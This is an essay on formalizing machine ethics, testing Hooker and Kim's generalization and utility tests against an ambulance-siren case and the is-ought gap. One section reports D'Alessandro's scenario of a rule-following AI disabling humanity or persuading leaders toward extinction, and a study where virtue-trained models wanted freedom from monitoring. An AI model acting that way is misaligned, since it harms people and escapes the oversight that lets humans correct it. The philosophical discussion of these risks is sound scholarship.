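- *Means, Reading 1*: an act treats someone as a means if the act, or something it causes, affects that person and also causes one of the act's goals.
- *Means, Reading 2*: an act treats someone as a means if the act, or anything it causes, affects that person, even if this contributes nothing to a goal.
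- *Permitted*: an act is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

In Lindner and Bentzen's example, Bob gives Alice flowers because seeing Alice happy will make Celia happy. Everyone benefits, yet the model forbids the gift because Alice's happiness is only a means to Celia's. If Bob also wants to make Alice happy, the model permits it. Lindner and Bentzen accept that this requirement is demanding. A taxi passenger, for instance, must take the ride partly so that the driver earns money.

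The same definitions give these results for McDonald's cases, including the party with one slice of brie left:

| Act | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Lock*, only to benefit other people | forbidden | forbidden |
| *Lock*, partly to make the driver happier | permitted | permitted |
| *Veer* | permitted | forbidden |
| Taking the last slice of brie | permitted | forbidden |

*Lock* treats the driver as a means on both readings, because locking the doors affects the driver and causes the good deeds that are the goal. But a designer who wants to make everyone happier, including the driver, also treats the driver as an end, so the model permits *Lock* even though the doors are still locked.

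*Veer* has the same structure as the trolley problem, which Lindner and Bentzen discuss. The pedestrian's death doesn't help save the passengers, so Reading 1 lets the car swerve. Reading 2 forbids it, because swerving harms the pedestrian and none of its goals benefits the pedestrian. However, Reading 2 also forbids taking the last slice of brie if another guest minds missing it. The model doesn't represent consent, so it can't distinguish a guest who accepts losing the cheese from a pedestrian who hasn't accepted being killed. Neither reading therefore blocks both of McDonald's cases without also forbidding harmless acts.

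Olson objects that the formalization depends on an informal and subjective notion of what "affects" someone. Lindner and Bentzen's own example of suicide supports this objection. Bob wants to end his pain by dying, and the model forbids his suicide because death, the goal, doesn't benefit him. Lindner and Bentzen reason that a person who no longer exists can't benefit. A modeller who recorded the end of Bob's pain as a benefit would get the opposite verdict from the same definitions.

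Like Kim and colleagues, Lindner and Bentzen need a further principle to require helping. If Bob lets Alice drown, he isn't using her, so the ban permits it. They add that, among permitted acts, an agent should choose one whose goals benefit the most people. This principle counts how many people the agent aims to help, whereas the utility test also counts how much each person gains or loses.

### Ethical machines and safe machines

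Even a machine that follows ethical rules perfectly may be dangerous. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, calls an AI safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans, and argues that several standard forms of deontology don't make an AI safe. Deontology is the family of theories that judge acts by duties and not only by their results. One popular version holds that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. D'Alessandro derives a surprising conclusion from it:

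1. Having a child brings about a life with both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harming someone is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
4. The benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. Having children is therefore wrong.

A person who believed this might simply not have children. A powerful AI might go further if it expected people to use it to create enormous numbers of new people, for example by colonizing other planets. To avoid taking part in so much wrongdoing, it might disable humanity first, or persuade a few leaders that humanity should die out.

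D'Alessandro also discusses Mogensen and MacAskill's related argument that if causing harm is much worse than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible, because almost everything we do slightly alters the timing of conceptions and so alters which people exist and suffer later. D'Alessandro accepts a reply from Unruh, who denies that causing harm is worse than allowing it when the behaviour doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. For example, driving to the shops may change who is born next year without making anyone's prospects worse.

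*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* offers the further reply that deontologists must accept Mogensen and MacAskill's conclusion only if they must also accept that having children is wrong, a claim most of them reject. This may be enough for human deontologists. But D'Alessandro worries that, while people abandon a theory when it has disastrous implications, we can't count on an AI to do the same.

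Hooker and Kim can give a better reply, because their tests don't assume that harms matter much more than benefits. The utility test weighs them equally, so a life with more happiness than suffering counts in favour of having the child. Disabling humanity would also block billions of plans. But if the definition of an ethical plan leaves plans that fail the utility test unprotected, a machine could override people's plans whenever it could rationally believe that this would do the most good. Protecting plans regardless of their utility would prevent this.

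Hooker and Kim are more optimistic than D'Alessandro. They argue that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical, because ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy, and that fear of such machines comes from misunderstanding autonomy. But this doesn't answer D'Alessandro, who is worried about machines that do follow ethical rules.

Recent experiments also suggest that an AI can have good character without being safe. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on answers that another model, or the same one, had revised to fit a written set of principles. Models trained with principles from Aristotle's virtue ethics did especially well at refusing to help with weapons, misinformation and other misuse. But they showed more of the attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as wanting freedom from constant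 monitoring. Models trained to be subordinate to humans showed the least of this, but were the easiest to misuse.

This result follows partly from the choice of principles, since Del Pinal and colleagues included autonomy and self-worth in the virtuous set. Hooker and Kim's tests don't require a machine to value its own independence or to accept being switched off. Because the tests examine only the plans a designer has written, a rule base can't fail them for omitting a rule to accept being switched off.

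## Turning the test into a question of fact

We can't directly observe what an agent can rationally believe, so before gathering evidence we have to work out which facts the belief depends on. The ambulance that uses its siren on every trip is a good example because Kim and colleagues suggest what the evidence should be.

### From the formula to a question about drivers

Let:

- Sooner(a): an ambulance under a's control can reach its destination sooner by using siren and lights.
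- Siren(a): a directs the ambulance to use them.

The plan is Sooner(a) ⇒_a Siren(a), and its test proposition is:

◇_a P( ∀x(Sooner(x) ⇒_x Siren(x)) ∧ Sooner(a) ∧ Siren(a) )

The 2021 paper has a y under the arrow, probably left over from Kim and colleagues' 2019 version, in which y stood for ambulances.

We can reduce the proposition to something observable in four steps:

1. Siren(a) is up to a, so it needs no evidence.
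2. The part beginning with ∀x is a supposition. We imagine that every ambulance uses its siren whenever that saves time, emergency or not.
3. That leaves Sooner(a). Would the siren still save time in the imagined situation?
4. A siren saves time largely because other drivers give way. So we need to know how many drivers would still give way, and how much time the ambulance would then save.

The last step again takes P to cover how people would react. Kim and colleagues say that if most drivers would ignore sirens once everyone misused them, this is evidence that the proposition is false.

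### How much sooner?

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind 40 vehicles on a typical trip, and each vehicle that gives way saves it 5 seconds. These numbers and the percentages below are invented.

| Drivers who give way | Time saved | Sooner? | At least 90 seconds sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (today) | 3 minutes | yes | yes |
| 60% | 2 minutes | yes | yes |
| 30% | 1 minute | yes | no |
| 5% | 10 seconds | yes | no |

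In the third row, most drivers ignore the siren, which is the evidence Kim and colleagues asked for. But the ambulance still arrives a minute sooner, so Sooner(a) is true and the plan passes. Under the test as written, the plan fails only if the siren saves no time.

The predicate therefore needs a threshold. If we replace "sooner" with "at least 90 seconds sooner", the plan fails when fewer than 18 of the 40 drivers (45%) would give way.

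*Joint Statement on Lights & Siren Vehicle Operations on Emergency Medical Services* (Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues, 2022) sets a medical threshold, recommending the siren only when the time saved is likely to be "clinically important" to the patient. That is uncommon, since the statement reports average savings of between 42 seconds and 3.8 minutes, and only 6.9% of siren responses to medical calls lead to a potentially lifesaving intervention. The U.S. Fire Administration's *New Guidance on Emergency Medical Services Use of Lights and Siren* (2024) states that sirens do not save clinically significant amounts of time. Even for strokes, where minutes matter, *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* (Wham, Nicke and colleagues, 2026) found that patients who arrived with the siren on got a brain scan sooner, but did not get clot-dissolving drugs or surgery to remove the clot any sooner.

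However, we can't just insert the medical threshold, because C has to describe the agent's own reasons. Oddly, this makes the test easier to pass for a designer who would use the siren for smaller gains. A designer who would turn it on to save ten seconds passes as long as 5% of drivers give way, while one who wants to save at least 90 seconds needs 45% of them. A designer who adopts the medical threshold also passes, but for a better reason. If everyone had that plan, sirens would be rarer than they are now, and drivers would have no new reason to ignore them. The generalization test is hardest to pass with thresholds in between, which are low enough to make sirens common but high enough to need many drivers' cooperation. If the ten-second plan fails at all, it has to fail the utility test instead.

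### Which test needs which facts

| Kind of fact | In the siren case | Mainly needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | How much time a clear road saves, and how often sirens lead to crashes | all three tests |
| Reactions to a universal practice | Whether drivers would still give way if every trip had a siren | generalization |
| Expectations | Whether drivers take a siren to mean an emergency, and whether they expect the same of a self-driving ambulance | utility, sometimes generalization |
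| Values | How much people mind the noise, the danger and the wait for help | utility |
| Plans and consent | What other drivers are trying to do, and whether they have agreed to make way | autonomy |

Only the generalization test depends on what would happen if everyone had the plan. The utility test concerns this ambulance on roads as they are, so ordinary records can help. Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues (2019), in *Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk*, compared crash rates with and without sirens in American ambulance data from 2016. According to Kupas and colleagues, the study found that the siren raises the chance of a crash by 50% on the way to a patient and almost triples it on the way to hospital. Kupas and colleagues also cite a survey estimating that passing emergency vehicles cause about four collisions among other vehicles for every crash they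 are in themselves. A designer who counts only the ambulance's own crashes could therefore leave out most of the harm.

The autonomy test concerns the people who have to pull over. Kim and colleagues suggest that drivers implicitly agree to the rules of the road, legal or customary, when they get behind the wheel. That agreement plausibly covers making way in an emergency. It is less clear that anyone has agreed to make way for an ambulance returning empty to its station, but researchers could ask drivers in a survey. Patients have wishes too, and according to EMS1, a trade publication, some people who call an ambulance ask the dispatcher for no lights or siren.

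Kim and colleagues add that if people hold machines to different norms, this could affect generalization as well as utility, because machines may come with different implied promises. They cite a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who described a runaway mine train that would kill several miners unless somebody diverted it towards one. People expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. This is evidence that the norms differ, but it doesn't show what drivers would expect of a self-driving ambulance. They might forgive a paramedic for using the siren to get home for dinner, but stop trusting sirens altogether if they learned that software did the same on every trip.

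### A practice nobody has observed

Sometimes the universal practice already exists and we can observe the results, as in places where everyone pulls into traffic without waiting. More often, as with the watch theft, it doesn't exist and we have to extrapolate.

Some ambulance services come fairly close to using the siren on every trip. ImageTrend's *Lights and Sirens Usage Across the Nation* (2021) reports that, in its American records, ambulances used sirens on the way to 86% of 911 calls, but only 12% of transfers between facilities and 6% of medical transports. In a 2021 survey of emergency workers reported by FireRescue1, 18% said they used lights and siren for every 911 call, and 5% for every transport. Researchers could compare how drivers react to sirens in places with many and places with few.

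Suppose they did, and found that 90% of drivers give way where a fifth of trips have a siren, 86% where two-fifths do, and 82% where three-fifths do (again, invented numbers). If this straight-line decline continued, 74% would give way when every trip has a siren. The ambulance would save 148 seconds, and the plan with the 90-second threshold would pass. But trust may not decline in a straight line. It could stay high until drivers notice that most sirens mean nothing, then drop to 30%, and the plan would fail. The data from the three places fit both patterns equally well.

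Research on other alarms gives some reason to expect a drop. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which frequent false alarms make operators trust an alarm less and respond to it more slowly and less often. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with default alarms and another 15 with alarms adjusted to the patient's condition, which went off less often. The second group responded to a larger share of their alarms. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews driving simulator studies with mixed results. In some, false alarms made drivers comply less with collision warnings, while in others compliance hardly changed.

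Sirens also differ from these alarms because a driver who ignores one can see a large vehicle in the mirror and may be breaking the law. ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, mentions "alarm fatigue" among city drivers as a concern. In Malaysia, according to The Star's *Some ambulance drivers abusing siren during heavy traffic* (2012), many people suspected ambulance drivers of using the siren to escape traffic jams, but most still gave way. This is only a newspaper's impression, but it shows why suspicion alone is poor evidence that drivers would stop giving way.

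The best field data on giving way come from Karachi. Shaikh, Baig and Polkowski (2017), in *Effectiveness of media awareness campaigns on the proportion of vehicles*, sent trained observers to six places in the city before, during and after a publicity campaign. If a vehicle in front of an ambulance had room to move, the observers waited at least fifteen seconds before recording that it hadn't given way. The share of the 521 vehicles that gave way was 60.8% before the campaign, 79.7% during it and 77% afterwards. Earlier research in Karachi had named misuse of sirens as one cause of ambulance delays, along with traffic and negligent drivers.

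We would learn little about siren misuse by comparing the Karachi study with *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During "Blue-light" Driving*, because the Karachi observers counted only ambulances with a vehicle in front of them. The other study is a video analysis of 1,177 situations in which an ambulance needed the right of way. Other traffic obstructed the ambulance in only 2.1% of them, but in 77.4% a lane was clear or there were no vehicles in front, so drivers often had nothing to do.

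The campaign itself is more informative, because drivers' willingness to give way rose by 16 to 19 percentage points within weeks, though without a comparison city we can't be sure that the campaign caused all of the rise. So the number of drivers who would give way under universal siren use may depend on what else the city does, such as fining drivers or running advertisements. The formula doesn't specify these other measures, so whoever applies the test has to. The Karachi slogan urged drivers to make way because the ambulance might be carrying someone close to them. That appeal would presumably be less persuasive if everyone knew that many of the ambulances were empty.

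### Asking people

Kim and colleagues propose two kinds of survey for the watch theft. One would ask shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread. The other would ask people whether a thief could still get away with it, and Kim and colleagues would treat the result as a first approximation to what is rational to believe. Shop owners know something about their own behaviour, but the people polled may only be guessing about someone else's.

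Even people who answer for themselves may not behave as they say. In AAA Foundation's *American Drivers Self Reported Perceptions* (2021), 93% of drivers who had passed an emergency vehicle stopped at the roadside said they had changed lanes or slowed down whenever they could. In a British survey reported in Tyrepress' *Motorists want rules changed for emergency vehicles* (2012), around half of motorists were willing to break traffic laws to let emergency services through. The Karachi observers saw only 60.8% give way before the campaign, even with room to move. The countries and situations differ, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. But people know they should give way to an ambulance, so they are likely to give a flattering answer.

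Asking people about universal siren use is also difficult because they must predict how they would feel after months of needless sirens. A driving simulator would probably work better. One group of drivers could hear sirens only from ambulances on emergencies, while another could hear them from every ambulance and learn that most were on routine trips. Researchers could then count how many drivers in each group pull over. The second group would still have only an hour or two of experience, but researchers would observe their reactions instead of relying on their predictions.

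Surveys of moral preferences supply a different kind of fact. The Moral Machine website asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and by 2019 it had collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. One research team used these to infer the utility that respondents implicitly assign to, for example, saving a young person rather than an old one. Kim and colleagues object that this "utility" measures people's preferences, which may come from prejudice. If a culture cares less about a minority, a car built on its preferences would give less weight to that minority's lives. Leaving race out of the scenarios avoids this, but is itself an ethical choice. For the utility test, Kim and colleagues accept preferences only as a rough indicator of welfare.

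None of this helps with the siren's test proposition, because thirty million opinions about whom to save don't show whether drivers would still pull over. A survey of whether people approve of sirens on routine trips wouldn't help either, unless those who disapprove are also less likely to give way.

### Asking a language model instead

A language model can easily answer a survey thousands of times, so it could in principle supply reactions to practices that don't exist yet. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with about 105,000 participants. In each experiment, some people read a message or description that others didn't, and the model had to predict how much this changed their answers. Across 476 such effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results,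 where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern.

Models have been much worse at predicting particular people. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a model a large set of each person's earlier answers, and then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's.

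The first result matters more for the generalization test, because whether a siren still works depends on how many drivers give way, not which ones. The autonomy test depends on what particular people plan and have agreed to, and a correlation of 0.2 is no basis for deciding that somebody has consented.

Survey answers can make people look better than their behaviour would, and a model that predicted the answers perfectly would reproduce that bias. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) used behaviour instead, training a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, and also predicted choices well in altered versions of the tasks. Such data is closer to what the siren case needs, though choosing between buttons in a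 laboratory is very different from moving over in heavy traffic.

Nobody can check a model's forecast of a universal practice until the practice exists, but we can check its forecasts of smaller changes. Before trusting a model about sirens on every trip, a designer could use it to predict what happens to drivers when one city doubles its siren use or another cuts it. Kupas and colleagues mention ambulance services that have reduced siren use to between 20% and 33% of medical calls, so the model could be tested there. If it predicted such cases correctly, we would have some reason to trust it about the larger change, though it could still miss a sudden collapse.

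### How strong must the evidence be?

All this evidence gives us an estimate, but the formula depends on whether agent a *can rationally believe* that the siren would still save enough time. Hooker's 2024 paper in Nerode and Liu's volume adds the words "given available evidence", but doesn't set a standard for when such a belief is rational.

Suppose the designer's evidence gives a 20% chance that the siren would still save 90 seconds. One natural standard is that reason requires a belief when its probability is at least 95%, so □_a S is true if S is at least 95% probable. Since ◇_a S means ¬□_a¬S, the designer can rationally believe S unless the probability of ¬S reaches 95%, that is, as long as the probability of S is above 5%. The siren plan passes because 20% is well above that threshold.

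If reason instead requires us to believe whatever is more likely than not, the plan fails the test, because there is an 80% chance that the siren would save too little. The result therefore depends on which standard we use, even though the evidence is the same, and we can't determine the right standard with a survey or a simulator.

A stricter rule that let the designer believe only what is at least 95% probable would break the link between the two operators. When Anna covers her tossed coin, she could then rationally believe neither that it landed heads nor that it landed tails. Since ¬◇_a S is equivalent to □_a¬S, reason would require her to believe both that it did not land heads and that it did not land tails.

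In practice, the lenient standard lets a designer benefit from ignorance. Someone who has never looked into how drivers react has no evidence that makes failure 95% likely, so nearly every plan passes. To prevent this, "available" evidence has to include what the designer could find out with reasonable effort. It also can't just mean what people in the trade believe, because Hooker and Kim's operators are about what reason allows. *Knowledge and Beliefs of EMS Providers toward Lights and Siren Transportation* asked ambulance staff whether the siren shortens journeys, helps patients and makes collisions more likely. Those who had been in an accident did not answer significantly differently from those who hadn't. Both groups may have judged the evidence well, but the survey records only what they believe.

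A probability threshold causes a further problem because it doesn't behave like a box. If □_a S and □_a T are both true in ordinary modal logic, then so is □_a(S ∧ T), since whatever holds in every world separately also holds there together. Now let:

- S: fewer than 45% of drivers would give way.
- T: each driver who gives way saves the ambulance no more than 5 seconds.

With 40 vehicles in the way, S and T together imply that the siren would save less than 90 seconds. If S and T are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that both are true is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which is below 0.95. So the designer must believe S and must believe T, but does not have to believe the conjunction "S and T". If the siren would save 90 seconds whenever either claim is false, the plan passes, even though the designer must accept each premise of the argument against it.

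Longer arguments make this worse. With 14 independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 49%, so their conjunction is more likely false than true. Raising the threshold to 99% only means that the problem takes more premises to arise, and raising it to 100% means that hardly any plan could fail the test.

One way to restore the box operator is to choose a set of likely worlds with a total probability of 95%, ignore the rest, and require belief in whatever is true in every world in the set. If two claims each pass this test, their conjunction passes too. But many different sets add up to 95%, and the verdict can depend on which worlds we leave out. Keeping the probabilities and applying the threshold only once is simpler. The designer should estimate the chance that the siren would still save 90 seconds, allowing for doubts about drivers and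 about seconds per vehicle, and compare that chance with the threshold.

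## Whether ethics and observation can be kept apart

Hooker, Kim and Donaldson keep ethics and observation separate. Ethics supplies the formula that a plan must satisfy, and observation helps to settle whether a particular plan satisfies it. A survey might show that drivers would ignore sirens if every trip had one, but it could not show that plans must be generalizable. In 2021 Kim and colleagues wrote that learning from data "does none of the normative work" in their approach. They treat even people's moral opinions only as facts about what people think and how they are likely to behave.

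### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how one follows from the other. Kim and colleagues call this move the "naturalistic fallacy", a term that G. E. Moore coined in 1903. Their example is inferring that dishonesty is ethical from the fact that few people are honest. They take their precise statement of the is-ought gap from Singer's *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (2015): "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." A normative statement is one about what is right or what someone ought to do. Singer needed the word "relevantly" because a few trivial arguments with non-normative premises do have normative conclusions and are valid.

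Kim and colleagues illustrate the danger of learning from people's behavior with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from the people it talked to. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic tweets, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair built by Johnson and Kuipers learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians, but it learned good behavior only because those pedestrians behaved well. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method could produce a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

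Strictly speaking, neither machine committed a fallacy, because a fallacy is a mistake in an argument and copying people doesn't involve making one. A designer would commit the fallacy by concluding that the machine behaves rightly because people behave the same way. Microsoft's designers misjudged what people would teach Tay, but they presumably never drew that conclusion.

The Moral Machine website, which asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare, is a better example because some researchers have used the answers to make decisions. In 2018 Kim and colleagues remarked that "Opinions about a Machine" would be a more accurate title. They reconstructed the reasoning behind one system, by Noothigattu and colleagues, that treats the respondents as voters:

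1. The respondents together give the most points to saving the passenger.
2. The option with the most points is the right thing to do.
3. Therefore, saving the passenger is the right thing to do.

This argument is valid, but its second premise is doubtful. Kim and colleagues point out that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote. But they also note in their 2019 paper that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system makes "credible" decisions, not ethical ones.

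### "Machines ought to have our values"

Anyone who wants a machine to learn its values from people can get from what people value to what machines ought to value by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise. They argue that most people cheat a little and that whole societies have practised slavery. People who cheat also tend to forget about it afterwards, so a machine that copied them faithfully would have to forget too. Kim and colleagues also call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. In 2021 they added that the same problem arises again for the premise itself, since we can still ask which facts justify the conclusion that machines ought to imitate us.

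The evidence about cheating is a good reason not to copy what people do. It is a weaker reason not to follow the values people would endorse after thinking about them, because many people who cheat disapprove of cheating. The question about justifying facts applies to every ethical principle, including the generalization test. Hooker and Kim would answer that they derive their test from what it is to act for reasons. But someone who wants machines to follow human values could also offer an argument, such as that the people who live with these machines should decide how the machines behave. The is-ought gap means only that any ethical premise needs a defense.

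### Learning norms within limits

Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and their collaborators distinguished *top-down* approaches, which build ethical principles into a machine, from *bottom-up* approaches, in which the machine learns norms from experience. They recommended combining the two. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers on value alignment in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) and found that researchers still often cite these ideas.

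Allen and colleagues suggested that a machine might learn ethics through simulated evolution, or from trainers who reward good behaviour as parents do. Kim and colleagues object that this advice about teaching doesn't establish which norms are justified, and that a norm isn't valid just because it evolved. They concede in the 2021 paper that bottom-up learning involves no fallacy if ethical principles validate what the machine has learned.

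Arnold and colleagues proposed a different hybrid, in which fixed ethical rules limit what a machine may learn by watching people. Kim and colleagues ask what it learns within those limits. If it learns norms, the is-ought gap returns, and if it learns only facts, those facts alone can't tell it what it ought to do. The wheelchair can illustrate the difference:

| Approach | What the wheelchair learns from pedestrians | Why it keeps right |
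|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A habit of keeping right | Pedestrians do. |
| Norms within fixed limits | A norm of keeping right | Pedestrians do, and no fixed rule forbids it. |
| Kim and colleagues | The fact that pedestrians expect others to keep right | Keeping left would cause more collisions, so it fails the utility test. |

Arnold and colleagues can avoid the fallacy by adding a quite plausible ethical premise, that a local custom is acceptable unless a fixed rule forbids it. The two approaches differ in practice when a custom is bad in a way nobody foresaw. Suppose the pedestrians push past anyone who walks slowly. If no fixed rule forbids pushing, the wheelchair learns to push, whereas Kim and colleagues would apply all three tests to pushing. Their approach is more cautious, but it also permits any bad plan that the tests miss.

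### Prior's dilemma

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, who had earlier defended Hume's claim, argued that it was false. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of that name, presents Prior's argument as a dilemma about a sentence that is part factual and part ethical: either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot. This mixed sentence appears in two valid arguments:

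- The English commonly drink tea. Therefore, either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- The English don't commonly drink tea. Either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot. Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Hume seems to be wrong whether or not the mixed sentence is ethical. If it is, the first argument derives an ethical conclusion from a fact. If it isn't, the second argument derives one from premises that aren't ethical.

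The method depends on mixed sentences such as "If a plan's test proposition is false, a ought not to adopt the plan," written earlier as ¬Test(a) → O(¬Plan(a)). This is logically equivalent to Test(a) ∨ O(¬Plan(a)), which means either the plan passes or a ought not to adopt it.

Singer answers Prior by evaluating each sentence at a possible world together with a set of norms. A sentence is non-normative if, in any world where it is true under some norms, it is true under all of them. For the liar there are four cases:

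| Does the liar's plan pass the test? | Do the norms forbid the plan? | "Either the plan passes or the liar ought not to adopt it" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true |
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | true |
| no | no | false |

If our only premise is that the plan passes, the mixed sentence follows. But it is then true whatever the norms are, so it gives the liar no guidance and isn't, in Singer's terms, *relevantly* normative. If the plan fails, the mixed sentence is true only if the norms forbid the plan, so it doesn't follow from the failure and we have to add it as a premise. Singer's proof generalizes this. Premises that are true whatever the norms are don't rule out any norms, and neither can a conclusion that validly follows from them. Kim and colleagues made a similar point in a 2018 footnote, calling the ethical part of such a conclusion "groundless".

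### Schurz's theorem and the bridge

Gerhard Schurz proved a related result in 1997 for logics that combine the deontic operator O with the *alethic* operators □ ("necessarily") and ◇ ("possibly"). The result depends on whether the logic contains a *bridge principle*, an axiom in which the same letter occurs both inside and outside the scope of O. "Ought implies can", or O(S) → ◇S, is a bridge principle because the first S is inside the scope of O and the second is outside it.

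As Pigden explains in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, Schurz proved that without bridge principles, any "ought" derived from ought-free premises is irrelevant, meaning that we can replace whatever the "ought" applies to with anything else, even its opposite, and the argument remains valid. For example, the fact that the English commonly drink tea implies that either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot. It equally implies that either they do or every New Zealander ought *not* to be shot, so it gives no guidance on whether to shoot them.

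Bridge principles, which link facts to norms, let us draw some normative conclusions from facts. If ought implies can, for example, then Anna has no obligation to be in two places at once, because she can't be. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, accepts that such arguments are valid and states Hume's law so that it allows them. In Russell's version, facts imply a normative conclusion only if the premises guarantee that the conclusion stays true however we change the norms. Schurz found that "ought implies can" and "whatever is necessary is obligatory" let us derive from facts that something ought to happen only when we can also derive that it does happen, so these principles never produce an obligation that someone might break.

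The principle behind the generalization test is much stronger. Written out for any reasons C and act A, it is:

¬◇_a P( ∀x(C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ) → O( ¬(C(a) ⇒_a A(a)) )

C and A occur both inside and outside the scope of O, so this is a bridge principle by Schurz's definition. It is also nontrivial, because together with facts about how shops respond to theft, it implies that the watch thief ought not to have the plan, which the thief does have. If we made this principle an axiom of logic, facts alone would imply obligations that people break every day.

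Kim and colleagues treat the bridge as an ethical premise, so they don't derive ethical conclusions from facts alone. *Is, Ought, and Cut* (Gratzl and Pavlović 2023) proves for four deontic logics that consistent, purely descriptive premises never imply a purely normative conclusion unless that conclusion is a logical truth. This doesn't undermine the method, because the bridge is one of the premises and has both descriptive and normative parts. But it means that the ethical force of every verdict comes from the bridge, so we need a reason to accept it.

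### What could justify the bridge?

In 2018 Kim and colleagues wrote that their approach derives its ethical principle "solely from logical analysis". This can't be literally true if the analysis starts from premises without norms, because the derivation would then itself infer an "ought" from an "is".

One response is to admit that the premises include a norm. The universality of reason is a claim about what reasons *justify*, and the argument also assumes that agents ought to be consistent. Both are reasonable starting points, but anyone who accepts them has gone beyond pure logic and accepted something normative before deriving any ethical rules.

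The other way out is to define an unethical act as one without coherent reasons, which Hooker and Kim come close to doing. Pigden argues that the is-ought gap allows this. "Fritz has no wife" doesn't follow from "Fritz is a bachelor" by logic alone, but it does follow given the meaning of "bachelor". Nor can we derive substantive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, yet nobody infers that hedgehogs are outside the natural world. For Pigden, the gap is a fact about logic and leaves open whether moral facts are a kind of ordinary fact. He lists several theories that are compatible with the gap, including those that base morality on facts about what it is reasonable to do.

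Definitions can also help Hooker and Kim's opponents. According to Pigden, Hume himself defined virtue as any mental quality that gives a suitable spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and then held that observation can tell us which qualities have this effect. If that definition were right, surveys of suitable spectators could tell us which qualities are virtues. So the is-ought gap alone doesn't show that observation can never supply a principle, and Kim and colleagues also have to show that definitions like Hume's are wrong.

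They also can't easily use examples to defend their own principles. They criticized Anderson and Anderson for relying on ethicists' intuitions, arguing that we can't tell whether experts' intuitions are usually right without first knowing which principles are valid. But if intuitions about cases prove nothing, we can't count it in the generalization test's favor that it condemns theft, or against the test that it seems to condemn harmless tennis players. Their defense would then depend entirely on the derivation from the universality of reason, which has a disputed step.

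### Cohen's argument

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 2003 that any principle resting on facts presupposes another principle that doesn't. Applied to the siren, his argument goes like this:

1. Ambulances shouldn't use the siren on routine trips, because drivers would stop giving way if they all did.
2. Something must explain why this fact about drivers supports the rule. The explanation might be that we shouldn't act on plans that would fail if everyone had them.
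3. That principle doesn't depend on the fact about drivers. If they gave way to every siren forever, the principle would still hold, although it would no longer rule out using the siren.
4. If the principle rests on some other fact, we can ask the same question again. The explanations have to end somewhere, and they end in a principle that rests on no facts.

Kim and colleagues want this structure, in which facts enter at the level of particular rules and not below it. But a critic can deny the second step. The fact that fire hurts a child seems to be reason enough not to burn the child, without any principle behind it. Cohen could answer that we must then accept "if fire hurts children, don't burn them", which doesn't depend on whether fire does hurt. The critic can reply that we can move the fact into an if-clause for any rule, and that doing so doesn't show that the conditional principle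 explains our judgment about the child. The principle might just summarize many such judgments.

I think the critic's reply casts doubt on the idea that principles come first, but not on the need for at least one normative premise.

Cohen's argument also doesn't favour Hooker and Kim's principles over others. For example, the principle that machines ought to have human values, whatever those turn out to be, doesn't rest on any fact about what people value either.

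### Is rational belief a matter of fact?

Kim and colleagues say that a plan is ethical only if its test proposition is "empirically true". But the test proposition contains ◇_a, which they define by what rationality requires, and a requirement is a norm. In the siren case, two designers could agree that the siren has a 20% chance of still saving enough time but disagree about the test proposition, because they have different standards for when reason requires a belief. If standards for belief count as norms, the test proposition is normative by Singer's definition.

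Ethics and observation can still be kept apart despite this objection, but the line between them moves. The 20% comes from observation, the threshold from a norm of belief, and the principle from ethics. The threshold may itself be partly an ethical matter. Most of us want better evidence that a car's brakes work than that the weather will stay dry for a picnic, because more is at stake. If the threshold should depend on the stakes, designers have to defend it along with their principles and can't leave it to whoever analyses the survey.

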